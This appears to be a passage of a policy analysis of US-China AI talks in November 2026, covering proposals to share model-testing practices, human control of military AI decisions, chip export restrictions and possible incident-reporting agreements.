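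Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

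Exchanging testing practices could make both countries' AI safer, but each would need test results or inspections to confirm that the other was using them. Better tests would also help each country make its AI more obedient, which could increase the other's fear of dominance. The increase would probably be small unless the shared methods were much better than what AI companies already had.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent called the leaders' understanding that humans must take part in military decisions one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But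 that understanding wouldn't ease fear of a rival's dominance, because a general who used superintelligence to conquer another country could personally approve every attack.

VOA noted that no written statement included that understanding, but the leaders could put assurances in writing when they wanted to. On the same day, America, China and Russia published a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". A similar written pledge not to use superintelligence to threaten another country's survival would be only a promise, but it would at least address the fear of dominance.

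American officials gave Beijing more reasons to fear American dominance. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump repeated that whoever won the AI race would win. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that America seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Such an arrangement would address part of the shared danger but would not reassure China about American power.

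The AI dialogue may also be moving more slowly than the trade talks. The Board of Trade, which the two countries created after their summit in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. AsiaOne's and VOA's accounts of the Shenzhen summit mention no separate session of the AI dialogue, though officials may have held one privately or discussed its agenda during the leaders' meeting.

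Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow. At an event VOA reported on, he said China is near enough to America in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. But he also thinks talks could help each government understand the risks. If talks persuaded both governments that they might lose control of their own projects, inspections would become easier to accept. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could agree on something much smaller than inspections, such as a list of incidents each side must report and a deadline for reporting them.
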